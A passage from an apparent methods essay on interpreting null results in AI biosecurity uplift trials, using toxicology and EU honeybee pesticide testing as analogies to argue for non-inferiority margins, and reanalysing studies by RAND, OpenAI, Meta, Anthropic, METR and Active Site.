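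Other participants do not know how to use the model well. Their logs may contain short conversations and few follow-up questions, and their results may improve as the study goes on. A researcher who worked on the biology trial reports, in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, that 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Images might have helped them troubleshoot their experiments, but he says it will take more data to know whether that mattered. Researchers can first train participants on unrelated tasks and start the study only when the participants reach a set standard. Both groups should spend the same time preparing, or the training could explain a difference between them.

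### Tasks and samples that hide the effect

A task cannot show a difference between the groups if nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds. A pilot study can identify tasks of suitable difficulty, and recording which intermediate steps participants complete can show progress among those who do not finish.

Researchers who discover the problem midway may want to recruit more people. They could check the overall success rate without comparing the groups, as suggested in the previous section, but the European Medicines Agency warns that even this can substantially increase the chance of a false pass in a non-inferiority trial. The agency advises against the practice unless they use a statistical method designed to control that risk.

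Too little time has a similar effect to a task that is too hard, but many participants will still be making progress when the study ends, and the gap between the groups may still be growing. The researchers should use a pilot to measure how long skilled people take, and allow beginners considerably longer. They can also plan to record how long each step takes, so that a difference in speed is visible even if few people finish.

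The average participant may not represent the people who matter most. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 80% among the most able 5% of participants and does nothing for the rest. The overall rate rises by only three points, which is within a five-point margin. Such an effect may appear as a few very large gains in the AI group. Researchers can address this by recruiting enough highly able people to analyse separately and specifying that analysis in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues say that safety research should look at the worst-case help a determined attacker could get, whereas most research on people working with AI measures the average benefit to typical users.

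The study's data cannot show that the model it tested is out of date. The METR post reports that four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. It proposes an additional series of randomised trials, perhaps twice a year, to help developers interpret the quicker tests they run on each new model. The proposal is limited to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls.

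Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using completed uplift studies to learn how scores on standard tests relate to uplift, then predicting new models' uplift from their scores. This would be much quicker than a new trial. But any bias towards zero in the original studies would carry over into the predictions, and a relationship learned from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones.

### Comparison groups that will not give up AI

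STREAM warns that people in the comparison group may use AI after hours, a problem that is likely to grow as more people rely on AI. Possible signs include an unusually high success rate in that group, sudden jumps in the quality of people's work, and visits to AI services in their browser history. Researchers can provide monitored computers, block AI services, and ask participants anonymously afterwards whether they broke the rules. These measures work only on people who agree to take part.

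METR's two trials of AI tools for programmers show what can happen when people do not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). The first, from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

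| Developers in the second trial | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Neither result is statistically significant, and the interval for the new recruits appears to rule out a saving of more than 15%. But METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up, because developers had become reluctant to work without it. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

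Random assignment cannot correct for the tasks developers withheld, because they chose which tasks to submit before assignment. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a quarter of tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 12.5%. If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up, even a perfectly conducted comparison of the remaining tasks will find no saving, however many tasks they submit.

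Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their time on each task hard to measure.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true benefit, although it notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of about 6% from the original data and 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The adjustment deliberately uses values that favour a high speed-up, and the reanalysis does not present 20% as a best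 guess.

METR is considering several other designs. One would give all developers the same fixed tasks, so they could not choose which ones to submit. Another would assign each developer to work always with AI or always without it. This would also reduce selective submission, but it would deter more of the people who rely on AI and make effects harder to detect. Uplift studies generally already use fixed tasks and assign whole people to groups, so their main risk of bias comes from people who decline to join or who leave the group without AI. Researchers should report how many people refused to take part because of the ban on AI, and compare dropout between the groups. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Higher pay would suit uplift studies too, but shortening them could leave participants too little time to finish a difficult task.

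## How toxicology moved from finding no effect to showing safety

Toxicologists have dealt with null findings for much longer than AI evaluators have. Companies usually have to submit animal studies before they can sell a pesticide, and regulators have often taken a study with no significant effect as evidence of safety. Some regulators now ask the company to show that any effect is smaller than a stated margin. European guidance on testing pesticides on honeybees changed in this way within a decade, and scientists still debate the result.

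### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

In 1985 the biostatistician Irwin Bross published the paper *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard*. Ludwig Hothorn and Dieter Hauschke later applied the same terms to statistical tests in toxicology, using "proof of hazard" for difference tests and "proof of safety" for equivalence or non-inferiority tests.

Showing that a substance is safe can take many more animals than showing that it is harmful. Suppose a certain tumour never occurs in untreated animals, and a substance causes it in 20% of treated ones. An experiment with 50 treated and 50 untreated animals will find a significant increase about 98% of the time. If the substance is instead harmless, researchers need 299 treated animals, all without the tumour, to show with 95% confidence that it causes the tumour in fewer than 1% of animals. To show that the rate is below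 one in 1,000, they need 2,995.

A large hazard is easy to prove because it produces a large difference. Showing that a substance is harmless is harder, and the smaller the risk researchers want to rule out, the larger the study they need.

### The rodent cancer study

The standard test for whether a chemical causes cancer uses about 50 animals of each sex at each dose. Researchers give rats or mice the chemical for most of their lives, usually about two years, and compare the number of tumours with the number in an untreated group of the same size.

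If none of the 50 untreated animals has a particular tumour, four cases in a treated group of 50 give a one-sided p-value of 0.059, and five give 0.028. Researchers using the 5% threshold would therefore report no significant increase with four cases, although the true rate could be as high as 17% (the upper end of the 90% interval). Even if no treated animal has the tumour, the true rate could be as high as 5.8%, which would mean 58,000 cancers among a million people with the same exposure and sensitivity as the animals.

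The study also has little power to detect small increases. If the substance causes the tumour in 5% of animals, the treated group will have the necessary five cases only about 10% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, power is about 57%. Detection is harder still when the tumour also occurs in untreated animals. With five cases in the untreated group, 12 in the treated group give a p-value of 0.054, so the treated group needs 13 to reach significance.

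Toxicologists compensate by using high doses, up to roughly the most that animals can tolerate without other serious effects. A substance that causes cancer in one person in 10,000 at ordinary exposures may cause it in one rat in five at a much higher dose. The disadvantage is that they then have to estimate the risk at low doses from the results at high ones. An uplift study can similarly make an effect easier to see by strengthening the exposure, such as by giving participants expert help in using a model that doesn't refuse requests.

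### No-effect levels and the benchmark dose

For most harms other than cancer, regulators traditionally set limits for people by dividing the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) by a safety factor, often 100. The NOAEL is the highest tested dose at which researchers find no significant harmful effect.

The NOAEL tends to rise as studies get smaller. Suppose two laboratories test the same substance at 3, 30 and 300 milligrams, doses that truly affect about 4%, 30% and 97% of animals. One uses 50 animals per dose and the other uses 10. Both get results close to those rates, and neither has any affected animals in its untreated group.

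| | 50 animals per group | 10 animals per group |
|---|---|---|
| Affected at 3 mg | 2 | 0 |
| Affected at 30 mg | 15 | 3 |
| Affected at 300 mg | 49 | 10 |
| NOAEL | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Estimated dose that affects 10% of animals | 8.4 mg | 7.9 mg |
| Lower confidence limit for that dose | 6.3 mg | 4.1 mg |

In the smaller study, three affected animals out of 10 is not a significant increase (p = 0.105), so a dose that harms nearly a third of animals counts as having no observed effect. The company that paid for that study could get a human limit 10 times as high.

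The last two rows show the alternative, which Kenny Crump proposed in 1984. Researchers choose a small but measurable level of harm, called the benchmark response, and fit a curve to the results at all doses. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches that level. For outcomes that either occur or do not, the benchmark response is commonly an extra risk of 10%, where:

extra risk = [P(dose) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

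P(dose) is the probability of harm at a given dose, and P(0) is the probability with no exposure. The table uses one of the simplest curves, P(dose) = 1 − e^(−b × dose), in which a single number, b, determines how quickly the risk rises.

Regulators base the human limit on the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose rather than on the estimate. In the example, the two studies give almost the same estimate, but the smaller one has a wider confidence interval, so its lower confidence limit is lower. The company with the smaller study now gets a stricter human limit, and it can get a less strict one by testing more animals.

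Regulators still apply a safety factor to the benchmark dose, because that dose harms about one animal in 10 in this example. The benchmark dose also depends on the choice of curve, since several curves may fit the data equally well but give different benchmark doses, especially if every tested dose caused much more harm than the benchmark response.

### Honeybees under the old method

In the European Union, companies first test a pesticide on bees in the laboratory. If those tests do not rule out a high risk, they can run studies under more realistic conditions. The most realistic is a field study, in which researchers place hives beside treated and untreated fields and later compare the number of adult bees per colony.

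*Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of recommendations for these field studies. The first, a 2010 protocol, came from EPPO, a plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, and the later two came from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

| | EPPO 2010 | EFSA 2013 | EFSA 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
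| Largest acceptable loss of bees | Not defined | 7% | 10% |
| Condition for "low risk" | Not stated | No significant loss in a one-sided difference test at 5% | Loss significantly smaller than 10% in a one-sided test at 20% |
| Required power | None | 80% to detect a 7% loss | Not set separately |
| Recommended size per treatment | 1 field, at least 4 colonies | 14 fields, 7 colonies in each | 10 fields, 6 colonies in each, if the pesticide has no effect |

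EFSA's 2013 guidance kept the difference test but added a power requirement to keep weak studies from passing. EFSA largely followed the guidance in 2018 when it reassessed three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees*, its review of clothianidin, one of the three, uses the 7% limit. None of the field studies in the three reassessments had enough sites to meet the power requirement.

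Wintermantel and colleagues also cite a 2019 estimate by Franklin and Raine that none of 63 field and semi-field studies of neonicotinoids (semi-field studies keep colonies in large cages) had enough power to detect a 7% loss. Fewer than 27% of the studies could detect a loss of more than 35%, the level EFSA considers critical for a colony's survival. Most of the studies could therefore have missed an effect that threatened the colonies.

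The requirement was also harder to meet than EFSA had expected. Its guidance recommended 14 fields per treatment. In *Replication, effect sizes and identifying the biological impacts of pesticides on bees*, Woodcock, Heard and colleagues (2016) calculated that detecting a 7% loss would take 68 replicates, which they warned might be impractical. Wintermantel and colleagues estimated 41 sites per treatment. The estimates differ partly because they depend on how much healthy colonies vary, which is hard to know before a study.

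### Reversing the burden of proof

EFSA's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (Adriaanse, Arce et al., 2023) starts by assuming that the pesticide reduces colony size by more than 10%. The company has to reject that assumption with a non-inferiority test, and if it cannot, the conclusion is "high risk".

The argument for the reversal is based on the order of the tests. A pesticide reaches a field study only because earlier tests could not exclude a high risk, so it makes little sense to begin the field study by assuming that the pesticide has no effect. The new method requires the field study to provide positive evidence against the laboratory's warning, whereas under the old one a weak study could override that warning just by failing to find harm. AI developers often run uplift studies after quick capability tests give worrying results, so the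 same reasoning would apply to those studies.

The new method has no minimum sample size, because a company that runs too small a study mostly hurts its own chances of approval.

The new test's 20% significance level gives about the same protection as the old guidance was meant to give, although it looks lenient. Under the old guidance, a study with the required 80% power would have passed a pesticide that caused a 7% loss 20% of the time. The new test passes a pesticide that causes a 10% loss 20% of the time. The old protection, unlike the new one, disappeared if the study was too small. With six sites per treatment, which is typical, the old test would pass a pesticide that causes a 7% loss about three times in four, given the variability that Wintermantel and colleagues assume.

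Officials from the member states set the 10% margin for honeybees. To help them decide how large a loss to accept, EFSA's *Analysis of background variability of honey bee colony size* (2021) estimated how much colony size varies without pesticides. *Design and analysis of field studies with bees*, an earlier critique of EFSA's draft guidance, objected that the limits for a negligible effect lacked a convincing scientific argument. Natural variation gives the 10% figure a clearer basis, but it cannot show that a 10% loss is harmless, so the margin is still partly a judgement.

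The officials thought there were too few data to choose a margin for bumblebees and solitary bees, so they left it undefined. A non-inferiority test is impossible without a margin. EFSA instead asks for field and semi-field studies of these bees more often, partly to collect the data needed to set a margin.

Nobody has established how much a change in foraging behaviour reduces the size of a colony. The guidance therefore cautiously assumes that a reduction of more than 10% in foraging could reduce the colony by more than 10%, and applies the same margin and significance level. Researchers who use a stand-in for a dangerous task could make a similarly cautious assumption until they know how the stand-in relates to the task.

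### The objection from natural variation

In *Using equivalence tests in higher tier studies of honey bees*, Hotopp, Russ and colleagues (2024) accept that reversing the hypotheses is reasonable but argue that the new test can fail harmless pesticides. Wintermantel and colleagues describe them as risk assessors from the public and private sectors. Hotopp and colleagues took data on 48 untreated colonies from a 2014 field study in northern Germany and labelled 24 of them as if they had received a pesticide. Since none had, an ideal test would have passed them all.

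The difference tests found no adverse effect, but the equivalence tests classified at least some of the assessments as "high risk", which Hotopp and colleagues attributed to low power. EFSA measures the loss from the average of the untreated colonies. As one of several possible remedies, they suggested measuring it from the lower end of that average's confidence interval, to allow for natural variation between colonies, but said the idea needed further development and validation.

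Suppose the untreated colonies average 10,000 bees, with a 90% confidence interval from 9,300 to 10,750. EFSA's test requires the company to show that treated colonies average more than 9,000. The alternative lowers that threshold to 90% of 9,300, or 8,370, which widens the margin from 10% to about 16%.

### The reply

Wintermantel and colleagues argue that the original experiment was bound to produce failures because it split the untreated half of an ordinary field study, leaving only half the usual number of sites. The success of the difference tests is also weak support for using them, since such an imprecise comparison could easily have passed a harmful pesticide.

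To compare the two equivalence tests, they measured how much colony size varied within and between sites among the untreated colonies in the same German study. They used these figures to simulate 5,000 field studies for each setting, reduced the number of bees at half the sites by a chosen percentage, and applied both tests. With 10 sites per treatment, the alternative test passed 48% of simulated pesticides that caused a 12% loss and 26% of those that caused a 15% loss, although both losses exceed the limit.

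The table extends these results to other losses using a normal approximation, with precision inferred from the simulations. The approximation gives the same 48% and 26%.

| True loss of bees | Chance of passing EFSA's test | Chance of passing the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 53% | 89% |
| 10% | 20% | 63% |
| 12% | 11% | 48% |
| 15% | 4% | 26% |

The alternative passes more harmless pesticides, as Hotopp and colleagues wanted, but Wintermantel and colleagues found that it is no better at telling harmless pesticides from harmful ones. When they lowered its significance level from 20% to about 2%, it protected bees as well as EFSA's test did, but passed no more harmless pesticides than that test. Changing the baseline therefore has the same effect as relaxing the standard.

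How much the alternative relaxes the limit also depends on the quality of the study. By the same approximation, its real margin is about 18% with six sites per treatment, 16% with 10 and 14% with 20. A company with noisier data on its untreated colonies would get a wider margin, so it would have less reason to measure them carefully. That brings back part of the incentive EFSA was trying to remove. Wintermantel and colleagues add that the 10% limit already takes natural variation into account.

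This reply is convincing about the alternative test, but it does not settle whether EFSA's standard is too strict. A regulator could reasonably decide that rejecting 18% of harmless pesticides is too much. It could then openly raise the margin or the consumer's risk, so everyone could see how much protection it was giving up.

Wintermantel and colleagues also criticise EFSA for calling a pesticide "high risk" when a study was inconclusive. This wrongly takes an inconclusive result as evidence of harm, just as the old error took it as evidence of safety. They would use "high risk" only for pesticides whose effect is significantly larger than 10%, and call the inconclusive cases "high risk not excluded". Approval would still require showing that the risk is low, but the distinction would help a regulator decide whether to reject the pesticide or ask for another study.

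### How many sites the new test needs

The strength of the objection about cost depends heavily on the pesticide's true effect. Wintermantel and colleagues estimated how many sites per treatment, with six colonies each, would give 80% power. Their lower estimates apply when researchers account for how many bees each colony had at the start.

| Test and true loss | Sites without adjustment | Sites with adjustment |
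|---|---|---|
| 2023 test, harmless pesticide | 9 | 6–7 |
| 2023 test, 5% loss | 34 | 24–25 |
| 2013 test, 7% loss | 41 | 29 |

A harmless pesticide could pass in a study of roughly the current size. For a pesticide that causes a 5% loss to pass, the study would need 34 treated and 34 untreated sites, with 408 colonies in total, or about 290 after adjustment.

The increase from nine sites to 34 follows from the earlier sample-size formula, which divides by the square of the distance between the true effect and the margin. On a log scale, that distance is 0.105 for a harmless pesticide and 0.054 for one that causes a 5% loss. The first distance is 1.95 times the second, so the second pesticide needs 1.95², or 3.8, times as many sites. By the same formula, a harmless pesticide would need about 20 sites per treatment instead of nine if the consumer's risk were 5% rather than EFSA's 20%.

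These figures are based on the untreated colonies in a single study. EFSA had ranked that study fourth of seven for power, so it was not unusual, and EFSA's estimates of 10 and 36 sites are similar. But the simulations assume that colonies vary by the same amount regardless of the study's size. A study with 68 sites would have to cover a wider range of landscapes, which could increase the variation and therefore the number of sites needed.

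Researchers can adjust for the starting size of colonies by including it in the statistical model, or by allocating colonies so that the treated and untreated groups start with a similar average size and spread. The two methods worked equally well in the simulations. Wintermantel and colleagues prefer balanced allocation where possible, because researchers do it before the study begins and cannot choose a different adjustment after seeing the results.

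They warn against adjusting for anything the pesticide itself may change. If a pesticide makes colonies more vulnerable to disease, comparing only colonies with similar levels of disease would hide part of the harm. In an uplift study, researchers would make the same mistake if they adjusted for how well participants understood the task halfway through, since the model may have improved that understanding.

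Better measurement can also reduce the number of colonies needed. In *Reduction of variability for the assessment of side effects of toxicants*, Wang, Braasch and colleagues (2020) monitored hives before a cage study to select similar ones, then used photographs and video to count brood cells and track foraging bees. This considerably reduced both the variation between hives and the smallest effect the study could detect.

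### Checking that the bees were exposed

Reversing the hypotheses does not help if the bees avoid the pesticide. Honeybees can fly past a treated crop to feed elsewhere, and a field study would then find little difference between the groups even if the pesticide were harmful. EFSA therefore advises researchers to measure the pesticide residues that enter the hive and compare the exposure with a realistic worst case, the 90th percentile of expected exposure. If the bees in the study received much less than that, finding no effect does not show that the pesticide is safe at the worst-case exposure.

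The guidance also requires a positive control, a group exposed to a substance known to be toxic to bees, in cage studies and in studies that feed a pesticide directly to colonies. Uplift studies could adopt the worst-case rule, because confirming that participants used a model does not show that they used it as heavily as a determined attacker would.

### Whether regulators have adopted the method

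EFSA's 2023 test is still only a recommendation. The 2013 guidance never became standard either, because it lacked support from member states. They blocked its full implementation from 2013 to 2019, according to *Bee Guidance Document Saga*, a timeline by Simon Delso for the beekeeping group BeeLife. In 2019 the European Commission proposed a weaker version that left out chronic toxicity and harm to larvae, but the European Parliament vetoed it.

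According to slides from the European Commission (2026), member states can endorse the 2023 bee guidance only after the EU adopts changes to two sets of rules, which cover the data that companies submit and the principles that authorities use to evaluate pesticides. The slides list June 2026 as a possible date for a vote by a committee of member-state representatives, after which the Council and the Parliament would have three months to examine the changes. In July 2026, Wintermantel and colleagues still described the guidance as non-binding.

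The delay affects decisions about particular products. The campaign group PAN Europe quotes the Commission as acknowledging in March 2026 that a lack of suitable guidance had prevented an adequate evaluation of how the insecticide flupyradifurone affects bees other than honeybees. PAN Europe argues that EFSA could apply the 2023 guidance before it is formally adopted, much as it used the 2013 version to assess neonicotinoids.

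### A test for wastewater

The United States Environmental Protection Agency has used a similar test for wastewater since 2010. Its Test of Significant Toxicity compares small organisms, such as water fleas, in diluted wastewater and in clean water. For long-term effects such as reduced growth or reproduction, the null hypothesis is that organisms in the wastewater do at most 75% as well as those in clean water. The facility passes if the data reject that hypothesis.

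The agency also protects facilities whose wastewater has little effect. It chose significance levels between 5% and 25%, depending on the species and outcome, aiming for wastewater that causes a reduction of 10% or less to fail at most 5% of the time. The rule therefore defines both an unacceptable effect and an acceptable one, and limits the error rate at each.

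## Judging the published AI uplift studies

Readers can judge every published uplift study by what the researchers concluded, how many independent units they compared, how wide the interval is, and which margins it excludes. Most of the researchers were looking for an effect and set no margin in advance, so readers have to work out the excluded margins themselves. In the early studies, researchers graded written plans and answers, and in later ones they also watched people work in a laboratory.

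### RAND, OpenAI and Meta

The American research institute RAND published one of the first widely cited studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well, and experts graded the plans. RAND reported no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

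Each team's members worked together on one plan, so the independent unit is the team, and there were only 15 teams. Suppose they had been split as evenly as possible between the two conditions and had produced equally good plans on average. The 90% interval for the difference would still have extended about 0.9 standard deviations in each direction, which includes an effect large enough to lift an average team above 80% of unaided teams. If each team had three members, treating the 45 people as independent would wrongly shrink the interval to about 0.5 standard deviations in each direction.

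OpenAI's study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), had 100 participants, half biology experts and half students. Some in each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI called the gains mild and too small to be conclusive.

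People often retold "not conclusive" as "no effect", which the expert result does not support. A non-inferiority test can pass only if the margin is larger than the estimate. The estimate for the experts' accuracy scores was 0.88 points, so they would fail against any margin of that size or smaller, however large the study. Passing with a margin of one point would require a standard error below 0.073. With 25 experts in each group, the standard deviation would have to be below about a quarter of a point, and graded answers on a ten-point scale surely vary more than that.

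Meta reported two studies in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In one, 62 volunteers attempted a hacking exercise using only the internet, then another using Llama 3 as well. Because everyone used the model second, practice or fatigue could also have changed the results. In the other, pairs of people planned a fictional chemical or biological attack. Meta found no significant uplift in either study, and it concluded from the second that releasing the models was unlikely to increase the risk of such attacks. Finding no significant uplift is not enough to support that conclusion, because readers can't tell from it how large an increase the data would have allowed.

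### The dispute over multiple comparisons

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to OpenAI's correction and pointed out that the gain in experts' accuracy would have been statistically significant without it.

Researchers correct for multiple tests because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If a model has no effect and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need a p-value of 0.005 or less.

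The correction also lowers power. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level has only about a 50% chance at 0.5%. A developer who measures more outcomes and corrects for all of them is therefore more likely to report no significant result. Marcus's objection is sound in that respect, because a missed harm matters more here than a false alarm. But even without the correction, a null finding wouldn't show safety.

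The dispute largely disappears in a non-inferiority test where every outcome has to pass its own test at the 5% level. A model that is at the margin on even one outcome has at most a 5% chance of passing, without any correction. But each extra outcome also makes a harmless model more likely to fail. With ten independent outcomes and 90% power for each, a harmless model passes all ten only 35% of the time. Researchers can avoid much of this loss of power by naming one main outcome before the study.

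### Anthropic's graded plans

Anthropic's 2025 trials, described in the section on margins, were unusual in having published thresholds. Participants who planned with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who planned without it, below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable.

Excluding a 2.8-fold uplift with that estimate would require the ratio's standard error to be about 6% or less. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would take roughly 110 people in each group, far more than took part in these trials. Anthropic was therefore right to treat the result as too close to rule out the need for stricter protections. The later expert trial of Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated uplift of 1.97-fold, against a threshold of 2. Assuming the same standard deviation, excluding a twofold uplift would take about 2,900 people per group.

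### The Active Site trial

Hands-on studies are harder to run. Hong and colleagues describe earlier public ones as rare, and either very short or limited to ten or fewer people. Their own trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran it, calls it the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

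Half the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

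The trial avoided several faults that push results towards zero. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Firewalls blocked AI tools in the comparison group, and only four of its members reported using any, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Attendance was similar in the two groups, with 12 people in the comparison group and 13 in the AI group leaving early or missing too many sessions. The researchers lowered one success threshold after the study ended but before they knew who was in which group, because participants had received less material than the original threshold required.

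The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board. The funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

### Which increases the trial excludes

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an increase, so they did not set a non-inferiority margin. The table tests their result against several margins, using the same kind of calculation that produced their published interval.

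| Margin for the risk ratio | One-sided p-value | Does the trial exclude an increase this large? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | No |
| 2 | 0.07 | No |
| 3 | 0.014 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0006 | Yes |

The upper limit of the 90% interval is about 2.2. For these tasks, participants and models, the trial is therefore good evidence against a tripling of the completion rate, but it does not rule out a doubling.

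The trial had only 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a risk ratio of about 2.65 at this baseline rate), but it still excludes a tripling because the AI group happened to do slightly worse than the comparison group. If just three more members of the AI group had finished, seven instead of four, the trial would not have excluded a tripling (p = 0.08).

The trial's imprecision comes partly from the rates used to plan it. The researchers expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and recruited enough participants to detect that difference. Even if 18.8% had been right, a trial of this size would have had only about a 66% chance of ruling out a doubling of the completion rate when the model had no effect. At the rate they observed, the chance was closer to 30%.

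On the difference scale, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. The trial would therefore pass with a margin of eight points, the median in the UK drug trials described earlier. But a rise of eight points from 6.6% would more than double the completion rate, so the trial would pass without having excluded a large increase.

### What surprised the experts

According to a co-author's post for METR, the result is informative partly because it surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it. Several lowered their estimates of the current risk. Respondents to the companion survey had expected 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% with it.

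The trial clearly contradicts the second figure, because the 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate is only about 2% to 13%. It is less decisive about the ratio, because the forecasts imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's 95% interval, though just outside the 90% interval. Anyone who worried that a quarter of novices with AI would succeed therefore has good reason to worry less, but the trial gives less reason to doubt that AI could double a small chance of success.

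According to the post, the trial also established a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. This baseline will help researchers plan the next trial, but it rests on five successes and is therefore uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14%.

### Results for each task

The trial also reported success on each task separately, including a warm-up exercise and a measurement task that were not part of the core sequence.

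| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals for virus production and RNA measurement include a tripling. The first two tasks cannot show a doubling, because more than half of the comparison group succeeded. Only the DNA assembly result is real evidence against a doubling.

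Unlike OpenAI, Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task tests a distinct skill. Cell culture came closest to significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). Correcting for the four secondary outcomes would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, making this a null finding too.

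Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, with a 95% interval of one to 11 days. A developer could not claim from this trial that AI made no difference, even though the main outcome was not significant. The task results need careful interpretation, however, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and could start some only after passing others. Those who attempted virus production, for example, had already succeeded at cell culture.

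### The pooled estimate

The hierarchical model described earlier, which the researchers added after the trial, combines the results of all five tasks. It is Bayesian, so it starts from assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. Its 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and starting assumptions are right.

The model produced two estimates that are easy to confuse:

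- For completing the three core tasks, the risk ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.
- For a "typical" new task of the same kind, it was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The second interval happens to have the same upper end as the trial's original interval, but it estimates a different quantity. The estimates are above 1 because the model uses all five tasks and the AI group did better on four of them, even though slightly fewer people in that group completed the core sequence.

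Both results suggest a modest benefit. The probability that AI helps people is about 78% for completing the core sequence and 86% for a typical task. Using a normal approximation to the published intervals, the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is about 7% for the core sequence and 13% for a typical task. Whether 7% is low enough depends on how bad a wrong decision would be.

Hong and colleagues use the second interval to argue that uplift on an average task is probably modest and that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. That limit does not apply to a whole project. If a model multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three.

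### Progress through the steps

The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's plain-language account gives 16 of 17 steps.) If the steps were independent, this would be overwhelming evidence of a benefit, because the chance of a result at least this lopsided in AI's favour would be about one in 180,000 if AI made no difference.

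But the steps are far from independent. The same people attempted all of them, and someone who does not finish an early step cannot reach a later one, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to the end. The ordinal regression accounts for the order within each task and gives a much weaker result. The probability that AI helped people get further ranges from 81% to 96% across tasks. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, which the count of four successes against five does not show.

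Hong and colleagues repeat an error that is easy to make in this kind of study when they interpret one of the trial's secondary findings. They say that people who used AI more did not perform better at cell culture, and they take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But heavier users did somewhat better, with an estimated odds ratio of 1.39 for each standard deviation of use. The 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a strong one.

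### Why the result is not a worst case

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Participants received four hours of training in using AI before the trial, and more practised users might get more out of the same models. Other developers can also build tools that make a model more useful in a laboratory. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process, so the trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face.

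The METR post likewise says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate effects outside the laboratory. It also notes that this trial covers only one route to harm, in which AI helps a novice do practical work. A study of AI helping a team of experts design something new would need different participants and a different measure of success. It would also be much harder to run than the novice trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

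### How others reported it

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that "AI models provided no significant uplift" and that one fewer person finished with AI than without it. Both statements are accurate, but many readers will take "significant" to mean "large". The article would have been clearer if it had added that the trial's result could not rule out a doubling.

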